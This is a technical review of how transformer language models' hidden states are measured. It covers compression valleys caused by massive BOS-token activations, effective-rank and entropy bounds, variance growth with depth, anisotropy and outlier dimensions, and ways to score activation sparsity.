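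One of their own results is hard to explain if the tokens become alike. They measured entropy at several points inside each layer and found the marked drop only after a block's output was added to the residual stream. The normalised copy that the attention block reads often showed only mild compression, as did the outputs of the blocks. Normalisation gives every token a similar length, which would make the tokens look varied again if a few had been much longer than the rest, but not if they pointed in nearly the same direction.

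### One long vector is enough

A massive activation is an extremely large value in a few coordinates of a few tokens. It usually appears on the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which many models put before a text. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) cite earlier measurements of values 1,000 to 1,000,000 times the typical size and prove that such a token forces matrix entropy down. Two of them also worked on the study by Skean and colleagues.

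The proof is short. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest squared singular value, σ₁², is the largest sum of squares that the tokens have along any single direction, so the sum along any direction we choose is a lower limit for it. Choose the direction of the first token. That token contributes all of M, and each other token contributes its squared length multiplied by the squared cosine of its angle to the first. This gives

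σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where the alignment α is the average of those squared cosines, weighted by squared length. It is 0 if every other token is perpendicular to the first, and 1 if they all lie along the same line. The squares add up to M + R in total. With c = M/R, the leading direction therefore has a share of at least

p = (c + α) / (c + 1)

Entropy is highest if the remaining share, 1 − p, is equal across all the other directions. For a matrix of rank r, this leads to the bound

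H ≤ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(r − 1)

Suppose c is 1,000, the alignment is 0 and the rank is 100. Then p is 1000/1001, or about 0.999, and the three terms are 0.0010, 0.0069 and 0.0046. The entropy is therefore at most 0.0125 nats, and the effective rank at most about 1.01. Because c is the first token's squared length divided by the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, the first token in a 100-token text would have to be about 315 times as long as each of the others, if those were all the same length.

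The directions of the other 99 tokens hardly affect the effective rank. If they all point the same way, perpendicular to the first token, the entropy is 0.0079 nats and the effective rank is 1.008. If they are also perpendicular to one another, they span 99 directions instead of one, but the entropy only rises to 0.0125 nats and the effective rank to 1.013.

Centring doesn't solve the problem. If one of 100 tokens has a very long vector, subtracting the average removes only about 1% of the sum of squares along that vector's direction. Several long vectors cause the same problem. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues point out that n tokens with massive activations span at most n directions, so the effective rank would still be no more than about n.

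In a model that reads from left to right, the BOS token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state at a given layer is the same for every text. When this vector dominates the matrix, the measured entropy depends mostly on it rather than on the text.

### Testing the explanation in real models

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tracked matrix entropy and the length of the BOS vector across the layers of six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, using about 7,500 school mathematics problems. They also recorded the sink rate, the share of attention heads that give the BOS token an average weight of at least 0.3. The BOS vector typically became 1,000 to 10,000 times longer within the first few layers. At the same depth, entropy fell and the sink rate rose. The pattern was similar for code, web pages and harder mathematics.

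Changes in the BOS vector's length from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy (standard deviation 0.18 across models). The average correlation with changes in the sink rate one layer later was weaker, at 0.58. Llama 3 8B weakened both averages because its BOS vector is very long in almost every layer, which leaves little change to correlate. These figures probably depend on a few sudden jumps in each model, so they are better evidence that the changes coincide than that one causes the other.

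On 100 texts, the bound was well above the measured entropy in the early layers of Pythia-410M but almost equal to it in the middle layers. A simpler version that ignores alignment was nearly as close, so the length of the BOS vector was enough to account for the low entropy. We can't infer from this whether the other tokens were varied, because a long enough vector produces low entropy either way.

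In Gemma 7B, all vectors start out long, and the model reaches the same state by shortening every vector except that of the BOS token. It still develops a valley, as the theorem predicts, because the bound depends on the vectors' relative lengths.

In Llama 3 8B, the BOS vector becomes long when the first layer's feed-forward block adds its update. Deleting that update for the BOS token alone, while the model was running, tested causation. The BOS vector's length then stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' instead of reaching about 100 times theirs. Entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the sink rate dropped from 0.85–1.0 to zero.

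The paper's text gives these entropies in bits, but its plots show normalised entropy, which is entropy divided by its maximum. The values in the text seem more likely to be normalised too. In a matrix of rank 100, a normalised entropy of 0.5 corresponds to 10 equally strong directions, while 0.5 bits corresponds to only 1.4. For a BOS vector 100 times as long as each of 99 other token vectors, the theorem gives a limit of 0.10 nats, which is 0.02 of the maximum.

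In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, the BOS vector grows in more than one step. Deleting one of these updates restored part of the entropy, and deleting all of them removed the valley. The researchers also capped the largest values of the BOS vector in Pythia-410M. Lower caps raised entropy and generally weakened the attention sinks, though the effect on sinks was less regular. In some models, sinks persisted after entropy recovered, so a long BOS vector may not be their only cause.

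### Three ways to take out the first token's effect

These deletions are a form of ablation, in which researchers remove part of a model's computation to see what depends on it. They show that the long vector causes the valley, but they don't directly measure how varied the other tokens are in the normal model, because the deletion also changes all later computation. Without attention sinks, for example, heads have to spread their weight over other tokens, which may make those tokens more or less alike.

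Researchers can more simply leave the model alone and either remove the first token's row from the matrix or rescale every row to the same length. The table shows the effect of each option on the 100-token example, without centring, when the other 99 rows are either all perpendicular to one another or all identical.

| Other 99 tokens | Measure | Original matrix | First token removed | Equal lengths |
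|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | exponential of matrix entropy | 1.01 | 99 | 100 |
| Perpendicular | singular-value effective rank | 5.2 | 99 | 100 |
| Identical | exponential of matrix entropy | 1.01 | 1 | 1.06 |
| Identical | singular-value effective rank | 1.15 | 1 | 1.36 |

For the original matrix, the exponential of matrix entropy is 1.01 in both cases. Singular-value effective rank differs between them, but it is still only 5.2 for tokens that occupy 100 directions. Both corrections make the difference clear.

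Removing the first token tests whether the remaining tokens are varied in the normal model, but it works only if no other token has a massive activation. Rescaling tests whether the tokens point in different directions, and it handles any number of long vectors without identifying them first. It also erases differences in length between ordinary tokens, which may be meaningful. But normalisation does something similar before every block, so the rescaled matrix is closer than the original to what the next block receives.

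Wang tested the effect of rescaling on the unmodified Qwen3-0.6B. The singular-value figures in this table are for uncentred data.

| Layer | Token lengths | Covariance effective rank | Singular-value effective rank | Variance in the leading direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 28 | original | 1.06 | 120 | 99.5% |
| 14 of 28 | equal | 309 | 718 | 5.8% |
| Last | original | 193 | 771 | 13.4% |
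| Last | equal | 192 | 765 | 13.1% |

Layer 14 appears to have almost no variety compared with the last layer when the vectors keep their original lengths. Once the lengths are made equal, its covariance effective rank is higher than the last layer's, and its singular-value effective rank is only slightly lower. The last layer's values hardly change because Wang measured it after the model's final normalisation, which had already evened out the lengths.

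Wang attributes the original result to massive activations but does not identify the tokens responsible. The numbers are consistent with these being the first token of each text. If the activation vectors of the 256 first tokens pointed the same way and were about 155 times as long as those of the other 31,000 or so tokens, they would account for 99.5% of the variance.

A covariance effective rank of 1.06 can hardly fall any further, so a researcher using it as a warning sign could not detect damage to layer 14 as a drop without first rescaling the tokens. Singular-value effective rank has room to fall even without rescaling.

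The audit is limited evidence about the valley because it covers two layers of one small model and pools tokens from many texts. If the tokens within each text were similar but the texts differed from one another, the pooled rank could still be high. Prompt entropy, which Skean and colleagues used, would be low in that case even after rescaling.

### Why one study finds no valley in Llama

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted how many leading directions account for a given share of the variance. The count collapsed sharply in the middle layers of some models, but not in Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model in the ablation. The table shows the counts for 90% of the variance.

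| Model | Hidden size | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 838 | 1 | 914 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 1,129 | 794 | 611 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4,096 | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |

In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, it takes 240 directions to explain even 50% of the variance. This seems at first to contradict the finding by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues that Llama 3 8B is severely compressed.

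The likely explanation is the choice of tokens. Li and Subramani ran whole English sentences through each model but kept only the hidden states of nouns, verbs and adjectives. A BOS token is none of these, so its vector could not enter the matrix. The standard tokenisers for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 put a BOS token first. Those for GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 do not, so the first word of the sentence takes the first position and can acquire the massive activation. If that word is a noun, verb or adjective, its long vector enters the matrix.

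A small fraction of very long vectors would be enough to make a layer look low-rank. If 2% of the words came first in their sentences, and their vectors pointed the same way and were about 21 times as long as the others, a single direction would hold 90% of the variance.

This explanation is an inference, because Li and Subramani do not say whether they kept the tokenisers' default settings. They link the collapse to unusually large activations, which reach about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30–40 in Llama. However, if they took these maxima from the same selection of words, the maxima would also exclude any huge value on Llama's BOS token. Real differences between models could also contribute, since some architectures may develop smaller massive activations than others.

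Cheng et al. and Chun et al. found a rise in dimensionality instead of a valley, but they used only last tokens, which also excluded the first token. Their results can therefore be consistent with the valley even if the tokens within a text do not become alike.

### How much real compression remains

Where one direction holds almost all the variance, the other directions still contain usable information. Li and Subramani trained simple linear classifiers to recognise a word's grammatical form, such as plural or past tense, from its hidden state. Halfway through GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, where a single direction accounted for at least 90% of the variance, these classifiers were 96–97% accurate. Classifiers trained on randomly assigned labels did far worse, so memorising individual words cannot explain the result.

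Recognising which dictionary word a token came from was harder. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell from 85% in the first layer to 61% in the middle, possibly because the model discards some detail. But accuracy can also fall without a sharp collapse in rank, as it did in BERT, from 86% in the first layer of the base model to 51% in the last.

In the paper, steering (adding a vector to a hidden state to change how a classifier labels it) worked almost perfectly at all depths in most models. The one clear drop was in DeBERTa-v3-Large, which has no mid-layer collapse. These results do not support the abstract's claim that steering works less well in strongly compressed layers.

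Some evidence suggests that matrix entropy responds to content. When Skean and colleagues replaced more and more of a text with repeated tokens, Pythia-410M's entropy fell sharply in the middle layers. The first token may therefore have dominated these measurements less than in the worked example with a ratio of 1,000, where the other tokens could change the entropy by less than 0.005 nats. But a text full of repeats has less variety, so its entropy could fall without the model compressing anything.

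Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues themselves still regard the valley as useful compression. They divide a model's layers into three phases:

- **Mixing**, up to about the first 20% of layers. Heads spread their attention widely, which brings information from different tokens together. In some models, this phase lasts only one layer.
- **Compression**, from about 20% to 85% of the way through. The BOS vector is very long and entropy is low. Many heads attend mainly to the BOS token, whose value vector is close to zero, so they add almost nothing to the residual stream.
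- **Refinement**, in the last 15%. Token lengths become more equal, entropy recovers, and many heads focus on a token's own position or its immediate neighbour.

The account fits the timing of the changes, but the theorem gives a simpler explanation for the recovery. The vectors of ordinary tokens start to grow about 40–60% of the way through the model. By the end, the BOS vector is less than 10 times as long as these vectors, down from more than 1,000 times in the middle. At a ratio of 10 in a 100-token text, the bound allows an effective rank of about 20. Entropy can therefore rise late in the model even if the ordinary tokens are no more varied than before.

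They also measured how well different layers suit different tasks. Vectors from 25–75% of the way through the model gave the best results, both with linear classifiers and on the 32 tasks that Skean and colleagues had used. Next-token prediction, however, was best at the end. When the researchers applied the unembedding matrix to intermediate layers, perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction loss) fell from more than 10,000 in early layers to 10–25 at the end. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed nearly flat until about halfway and then rose.

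These results support the idea that middle layers are good for classifying texts and late layers for predicting words, but they don't show that compression is what makes middle layers good for classification. A direct test would be to delete the updates that lengthen the BOS vector and see whether the middle layers become worse at classification. The ablation measured entropy, attention and vector lengths, but not performance on either task.

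*Variable-Width Transformers* (Wu, Sieberling and colleagues, 2026) treats the valley as a defect. Its models have layers that narrow until three-quarters of the way through and then widen again. With 2 billion parameters, this design reached a loss of 2.726 nats, compared with 2.751 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. Normalised entropy fell almost to zero in the ordinary model's middle layers but stayed higher in the new design. Wu and colleagues concluded that the ordinary model's tokens had collapsed into a few directions, and that the new design reduced this waste of capacity.

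A long first vector could produce the same near-zero entropy without any such collapse, and they report no check for it. The new design might avoid the valley because its first token grows less. Its narrow layers also leave some coordinates of the residual stream unchanged from earlier layers, and including these coordinates in the measurement could raise entropy. The lower loss is an advantage, but it doesn't explain why the entropy differs. Measuring both models again without the first token, or with all tokens scaled to equal length, would show whether the content of the text was ever compressed.

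## Variance, vector length and shared direction

Hidden states can be long vectors that differ little from token to token, and they can also differ a lot while pointing in roughly the same direction. Researchers use the word "variance" for more than one of these properties, so readers can't always tell which one grows as a text passes through a model.

### What "variance" can mean

The four-token example has a total variance of 5. The two coordinate variances add up to this total, and so do the variances along the two principal directions. These variances all measure differences between tokens, so adding the same vector to every token would leave them unchanged.

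However, it would change the tokens' lengths. The average squared length of the hidden states equals the total variance plus the squared length of the average vector. In the example this is 5 + 26 = 31, so most of the average squared length comes from the average vector, which the tokens share.

Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, compute variance differently, taking it across the coordinates of each token and then averaging over tokens. The four tokens have variances of 4, 4, 9 and 1, which average 4.5. If a token's coordinates average about zero, this variance is roughly its squared length divided by the hidden size, so it effectively measures length. It can be large even if every token has the same vector and the total variance is zero.

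### Why hidden states get longer with depth

Normalisation gives every block an input of similar size, so early in training, blocks at every depth produce updates of similar size. Nothing shrinks the residual stream between blocks. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if the updates are independent, their squared lengths add up.

Suppose each update has a variance of 1. After 63 updates the stream has a variance of 63, and the next update raises it to 64. That update contributes 1/64 of the variance, or 1.6%, and turns the vector by only about 7 degrees. It would have to be about eight times as long to match the stream's length. A model can learn to produce longer updates in later layers, but Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) note in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters,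 discourages this.

Real updates are not independent, because each layer's input includes the updates from earlier layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the updates of different layers on about 100,000 tokens using cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

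In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers' updates had an average similarity of about −0.2, so each layer partly cancelled the previous layer's update. Updates from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or positively aligned. OLMo 7B learned this pattern during training, since it was absent early on and appeared about a fifth of the way through.

With 64 updates of length 1, a similarity of −0.2 between neighbours lowers the squared length of their sum from 64 to 39. But only 63 pairs are neighbours, and an average similarity of 0.02 among the other 1,953 pairs would raise it to 117. Corrections between neighbours can therefore slow the growth without stopping it.

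### Deep layers that change little

Csordás and his co-authors measured the length of each layer's update relative to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B, on ten school mathematics problems. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. Independent updates of equal size would produce a gradual decline from the start, so they can't fully explain this pattern. For much of the first half, the updates pointed against the stream, and in the second half they reinforced it.

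Small updates can still matter. When the researchers skipped a layer in the second half of the model, later layers' updates and the predictions for later tokens changed little. But the prediction for the current token depended on late layers about as much as on early ones. The researchers concluded that late layers mostly refine the next-token probabilities.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle by which each layer turns the hidden state. In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned it by almost 90 degrees, while most middle layers turned it by much smaller angles that were similar to one another. For about 0.4% of tokens, the hidden state barely turned in the middle layers. The ones the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents, which is consistent with massive activations making these vectors too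 long for later updates to turn much.

Across the Pythia models, the average angle in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to depth, so doubling the number of layers roughly halved it. If the layers' updates were independent and equal in size, doubling the number of layers would reduce the angle by only about 30%. Liu and colleagues suggest that many layers do similar work and average out one another's errors. The Pythia models also differ in width, though, so depth may not be the only cause.

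Muhtar and colleagues trained models that differed only in depth, from 12 to 32 layers. They then replaced each layer with the linear map that best approximated it, and counted the layer as effective if the replacement raised the loss by more than 10%.

| Layers | Effective layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 13 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 15 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 18 | 13.47 |

The 20 extra layers added only six effective layers, though perplexity kept improving. The exact counts are uncertain because the paper's text puts the share of effective layers in the 12-layer model at 75%, while its table lists all 12 as effective.

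A layer can also fail this test and still be useful. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) replaced the last layer of Mistral 7B with a linear map, which raised perplexity by 1.71. Skipping only that layer's feed-forward block raised it by 3.05, so the layer's computation mattered, but much of it was close to linear.

Muhtar and colleagues attribute the weak deep layers to variance growth, and cite a theorem that assumes the growth is exponential. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the idea that the residual stream is much larger than each update, because a vector can grow by a fixed percentage at every layer only if each update is at least that percentage of its length.

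If variance growth were the main cause, limiting it should make deep layers more useful. LayerNorm Scaling limits it by dividing the normalised input of layer l by the square root of l. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that this method did not discernibly improve the use of depth, and that it concentrated computation in earlier layers.

If the updates shrink in proportion to their inputs, the 64th has a variance of 1/64 and the stream reaches a variance of only 4.7 instead of 64. But the last update then makes up 0.3% of the stream's variance instead of 1.6%. Training can alter these proportions. Other designs also normalise each block's output. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) credits this with slower variance growth and better-behaved training in very deep models.

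### Anisotropy

Anisotropy is the tendency of hidden states to share a direction. The most common measure is the average cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) was the first paper to measure it widely in language models. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to nearly 1 in the last layer.

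Similarity scores are hard to interpret without this baseline. If random pairs of words have an average similarity of 0.99, two uses of the same word that score 0.95 are less alike than unrelated words typically are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-pair average from such scores.

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) also uses a more direct measure, the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. If all the vectors are equally long, the square of this ratio is their average cosine similarity, so a ratio of 0.9 corresponds to an average similarity of about 0.81.

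High anisotropy in this sense does not imply a low covariance effective rank. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) distinguishes the two by reporting cosine similarity alongside IsoScore, which measures how evenly variance is spread. Adding the same long vector to every token vector brings the average similarity close to 1 but leaves the covariance matrix unchanged. Conversely, if the token vectors lie on a single line through zero, with half on each side, their average similarity is about 0 but their covariance effective rank is 1.

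### How a few coordinates dominate cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so researchers can calculate how much each coordinate contributes. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) did this for 500,000 pairs of tokens in four 12-layer models with 768 coordinates each.

| Model | Layer | Average similarity | Share from the top coordinate | Share from the top three |
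|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

These coordinates are outlier dimensions, whose values are far larger than those of the other coordinates across many tokens. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of 180 is about 70 times the sum of the squares of the other 767 coordinates.

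If an outlier dimension has nearly the same value for every token, it raises all similarities, but the other dimensions still determine which pairs are most alike. If its value varies a lot, it can also determine which pairs are most alike. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top dimension and recalculated the similarities. In XLNet's last layer, the new values explained 3% of the variation in the old ones. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82%, but this fell to 23% when the researchers removed the top three dimensions.

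The models' predictions depended much less on these coordinates than the similarity scores did. In GPT-2 and XLNet, setting a dominant coordinate to zero barely changed the predicted probabilities. The gap between the effect on similarity and the effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. The dominant coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, so similarity scores partly reflected punctuation and position.

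Standardising the coordinates, which includes centring them, removes this dominance. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in almost every layer, except the early layers of BERT, it also made similarity scores agree better with people's ratings of how alike two words are. The late layers, which had seemed to represent word meaning poorly, then did as well as the middle layers or better.

Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models. It failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions varied so much that they still dominated after centring. Standardising has the drawback, noted earlier, that the result depends on the choice of axes, but this matters less here because the outliers lie along individual coordinates.

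### Newer models

Average similarity is still very high in newer models, but in most model families it no longer peaks at the end, as it did in GPT-2. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) examined BLOOM, OPT, XGLM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3. Similarity exceeded 0.85 in the middle layers of every model and reached 0.99 in some layers of OPT and Qwen3. In most families it rose quickly, stayed high and dropped sharply in the last two layers.

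This is relevant to the compression valley. Average cosine similarity ignores vector length, so a few very long vectors can't produce these values, and ordinary tokens must share a direction. Even if 100 tokens had vectors of equal length, an average similarity of 0.85 would put at least about 85% of their summed squared length along one direction. The exponential of matrix entropy could then be no more than about 3.

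In these models, removing the first token would therefore not restore a high matrix entropy without centring. A shared direction is also consistent with the high covariance effective rank of 309 that Wang found in the middle of Qwen3-0.6B after equalising the vector lengths, because centring removes that direction.

Outlier dimensions still exist but don't always hold much of the variance. Across eight models, Chakraborty and colleagues found that the largest coordinate held about 9% of the centred variance on average, and the top five together held about 19%. A coordinate with a large constant value would raise cosine similarity but would not show up in these figures.

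Outlier dimensions affect predictions more than the older results suggest. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found between 4 and 38 of them in the last layer of each of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Setting them to zero cut OLMo2-13B's accuracy at predicting the next token from 52.1% to 41.0%, and Qwen-14B's from 49.9% to 32.2%. Removing the same number of random dimensions changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

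In most of the models, the outlier dimensions favoured common words. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outlier dimensions in OLMo2-13B, the model predicted "the" for 21,532 of 50,000 texts. OPT-13B and Gemma-9B were exceptions, losing less than half a point of accuracy without their outliers. These results may differ from Timkey and van Schijndel's because the models were different, or because the earlier study zeroed coordinates one at a time.

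In Gemma 3 models, *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found a single outlier coordinate that made the directions for negation in four languages look much more alike. However, setting it to zero did not change the effect of adding or removing those directions.

### Does high variance mean importance?

Many methods for analysing or compressing a model keep the directions with the most variance and discard the rest. Li and colleagues, whose SciQ test of OLMo-2-7B was described earlier, also removed or kept the top directions of five other models. The table shows accuracy for the top 10 and 50 directions. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

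| Model | Unmodified | Without top 10 | Only top 10 | Without top 50 | Only top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 83.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 86.6% | 85.5% | 23.2% | 85.9% | 32.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 88.4% | 88.0% | 21.9% | 87.3% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 90.6% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 95.3% | 94.3% | 19.9% | 95.4% | 32.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 97.0% | 30.8% |

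Removing the top 10 directions from OLMo-2-7B lowered its score by just 0.4 points, while keeping only those 10 made it do worse than guessing. One possible reason is that those 10 directions favoured common words, which could make a wrong option look more likely than the right one.

Removing the top directions lowered the score by at most 1.1 points in any of the six models, which is strong evidence that they are not needed for this task. Keeping only the top 10 of OLMo-2-7B's 4,096 directions is less informative, because this discards 99.8% of them and any other 10 might have done just as badly. Without random or low-variance directions as a control, we can't conclude that high-variance directions matter less than others.

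Removing the top 50 directions hardly changed accuracy, and Li and colleagues did not test how many of the remaining thousands the models need. Their conclusion that language understanding requires the full spectrum therefore goes further than their results. Multiple-choice accuracy is also a coarse measure, because a model only has to score the right option above three others. It could keep its accuracy while becoming worse at predicting ordinary text.

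To measure prediction directly, Salfati projected GPT-2's hidden states in layers 3 to 8 onto their top directions and calculated perplexity on new text.

| Directions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

Discarding 0.1% of the variance tripled perplexity. However, two directions held 90% of the variance after layer 3, which could well be caused by massive activations on a few tokens. If those tokens accounted for 99% of the total variance, 0.1% of the total would equal 10% of the variance among the other tokens. Errors can also build up from projecting several layers in a row.

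Salfati describes importance as variance multiplied by sensitivity, where sensitivity is the effect of a small change of fixed size along a direction. He found that sensitivity is roughly equal in all directions and concluded that importance is spread broadly. But under his formula, equal sensitivity would make importance as concentrated as variance. The projection results support the claim in his title better than this argument does.

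Small differences can matter at the last step because the choice between two words depends on the difference between their scores. After "She poured the milk into the", a model might give "cup" and "glass" the same score. Raising both scores by the same large amount leaves them tied, but raising just one slightly makes that word the more likely of the two.

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested this in ten models by changing the final hidden state along the 5% of directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least. These changes moved the scores less than random changes of equal length, but altered the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. A tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss. Xu ranked directions by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them, not by their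 variance in the hidden states, so the experiment doesn't prove that low-variance directions matter most.

In controlled experiments, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared features that contributed equally to a network's output. Their shares of the variance still differed, depending on factors such as how complex each feature was and when the network learned it.

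*From Stories to Features* (2026) nudged hidden states along about 1,000 directions per layer and measured whether the feed-forward block amplified or shrank the nudge. The block tended to amplify nudges more along higher-variance directions, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.88. A layer can therefore process high-variance directions differently even if removing them barely affects a multiple-choice score.

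## Activation sparsity: how many coordinates or neurons carry the signal

Sparsity describes individual coordinates, unlike effective rank and variance, which describe directions. Researchers apply the word to several parts of a transformer, so two papers on "activation sparsity" may have measured different things.

### Neurons, hidden states and learned features

ReLU produces exact zeros because it turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a feed-forward block that uses ReLU, a neuron with a negative input therefore adds nothing to the residual stream.

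Most current language models use a gated feed-forward block. It computes two long lists of numbers from the same normalised hidden state, passes one (the gate) through a smooth function such as SiLU, and multiplies the lists entry by entry. SiLU turns −5 into −0.03, for example, so these blocks produce many values near zero but almost no exact zeros.

Nothing pushes the coordinates of the residual stream towards zero. A hidden state is sparse only in the sense that a few coordinates, such as outlier dimensions, can account for much of its squared length.

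Sparse features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and to reconstruct the original from that list. A hidden state with no small coordinates can still consist of very few nonzero features. Because training rewards zeros, the number of zeros depends on the autoencoder as well as the model.

### Five ways to score a vector

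The table applies five measures to a vector of four entries, and then to the same vector divided by ten.

| Measure | What it calculates | (4, −2, 0.05, 0) | (0.4, −0.2, 0.005, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero fraction | share of entries that equal zero | 25% | 25% |
| Fixed threshold | share of entries below 0.01 in absolute value | 25% | 50% |
| Relative threshold | share of entries below 10% of the largest absolute value | 50% | 50% |
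| Top-25% energy | largest quarter of the entries' share of the summed squares | 80% | 80% |
| Hoyer sparsity | formula below | 0.65 | 0.65 |

For a vector h with d entries,

Hoyer sparsity = (√d − Σ|hᵢ| / √Σhᵢ²) / (√d − 1)

This is 0 if all entries have the same absolute value and 1 if only one entry differs from zero.

Only the fixed threshold gives a different result after the division. If a hidden state's coordinates follow a Gaussian distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1, about 0.8% of them are below 0.01 in absolute value. With a standard deviation of 0.1, about 8% are, although the distribution has the same shape. A fixed threshold therefore partly measures scale, and because the norms of hidden states grow with depth, it can show sparsity falling from layer to layer when only the scale has changed. Wang and colleagues used this threshold on hidden states and saw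 a clearer pattern across benchmarks in the lower layers, where values tend to be smallest.

A relative threshold avoids this problem but depends entirely on the largest coordinate. If one coordinate is 1,000 and the others are around 1, a threshold of 1% of the maximum is 10, so only the largest coordinate counts as active.

Top-k energy and Hoyer sparsity need a baseline because even random vectors score above zero. In a long vector of Gaussian values, the largest 5% of coordinates hold about 28% of the summed squares, and the largest 10% hold about 44%. The Hoyer sparsity of such a vector is about 0.20. Activations with scores near these values are no more concentrated than random Gaussian vectors.

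### The choice of axes

Rotating the axes leaves effective rank unchanged but can change sparsity from its maximum to its minimum. The vector (1, 0, 0, 0) has a Hoyer sparsity of 1 and a top-25% energy of 100%. A rotation can turn it into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has the same length but a Hoyer sparsity of 0 and a top-25% energy of 25%.

This is mainly a problem for hidden states, since the nonlinear function gives feed-forward neurons natural axes.

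In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) use a popular sparsity measure that they call effective rank. They divide each squared coordinate of a single hidden state by the sum of the squared coordinates, take the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and divide by the number of coordinates. The name is confusing because this is another measure of how concentrated a vector is. A matrix with one nonzero row always has a rank of 1, but the rotation above would raise their measure from 0.25 to 1. For long Gaussian vectors, the measure is about 0.48.

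### Exact zeros in ReLU models

Much of the interest in sparse neurons goes back to *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022), in which Li, You and colleagues trained T5, a language model that fills in missing stretches of text, and a vision transformer, both with ReLU. At the start of training, about 50% of neuron outputs in T5-Base were nonzero, because random weights give positive and negative inputs about equally often. By the end, an average of 2.7% were nonzero, ranging from 1.1% to 12.0% across layers.

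In the first layer of a trained T5, 93.5% of neurons were active on fewer than a tenth of about 410,000 tokens, but every neuron was active on at least a few, so the set of active neurons varied from token to token.

Larger models had a smaller share of active neurons. Widening only the feed-forward blocks also lowered the share, but it raised the number of active neurons. For example, 3% of 3,000 neurons is 90, and 2% of 10,000 is 200. Whether a wider model counts as sparser can therefore depend on whether a paper reports percentages or counts.

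The zeros don't necessarily show that the network has found a compact description of its data. Li, You and colleagues trained the vision model on images with random labels, so there was no meaningful link between images and labels to learn. Even then, fewer than 10% of neurons were active in each layer. The researchers suggested that the training process itself causes the sparsity, and showed in a simplified network that the first updates tend to push activations down.

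Language models later moved to smoother activation functions, but some now use squared ReLU, which still produces exact zeros. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that 92.7% of the feed-forward activations in Nemotron-H-8B were zero. The average varied little across 256 batches of text and never fell below 91.8%. In a small model they trained, the share of zeros rose from about 50% to 82%.

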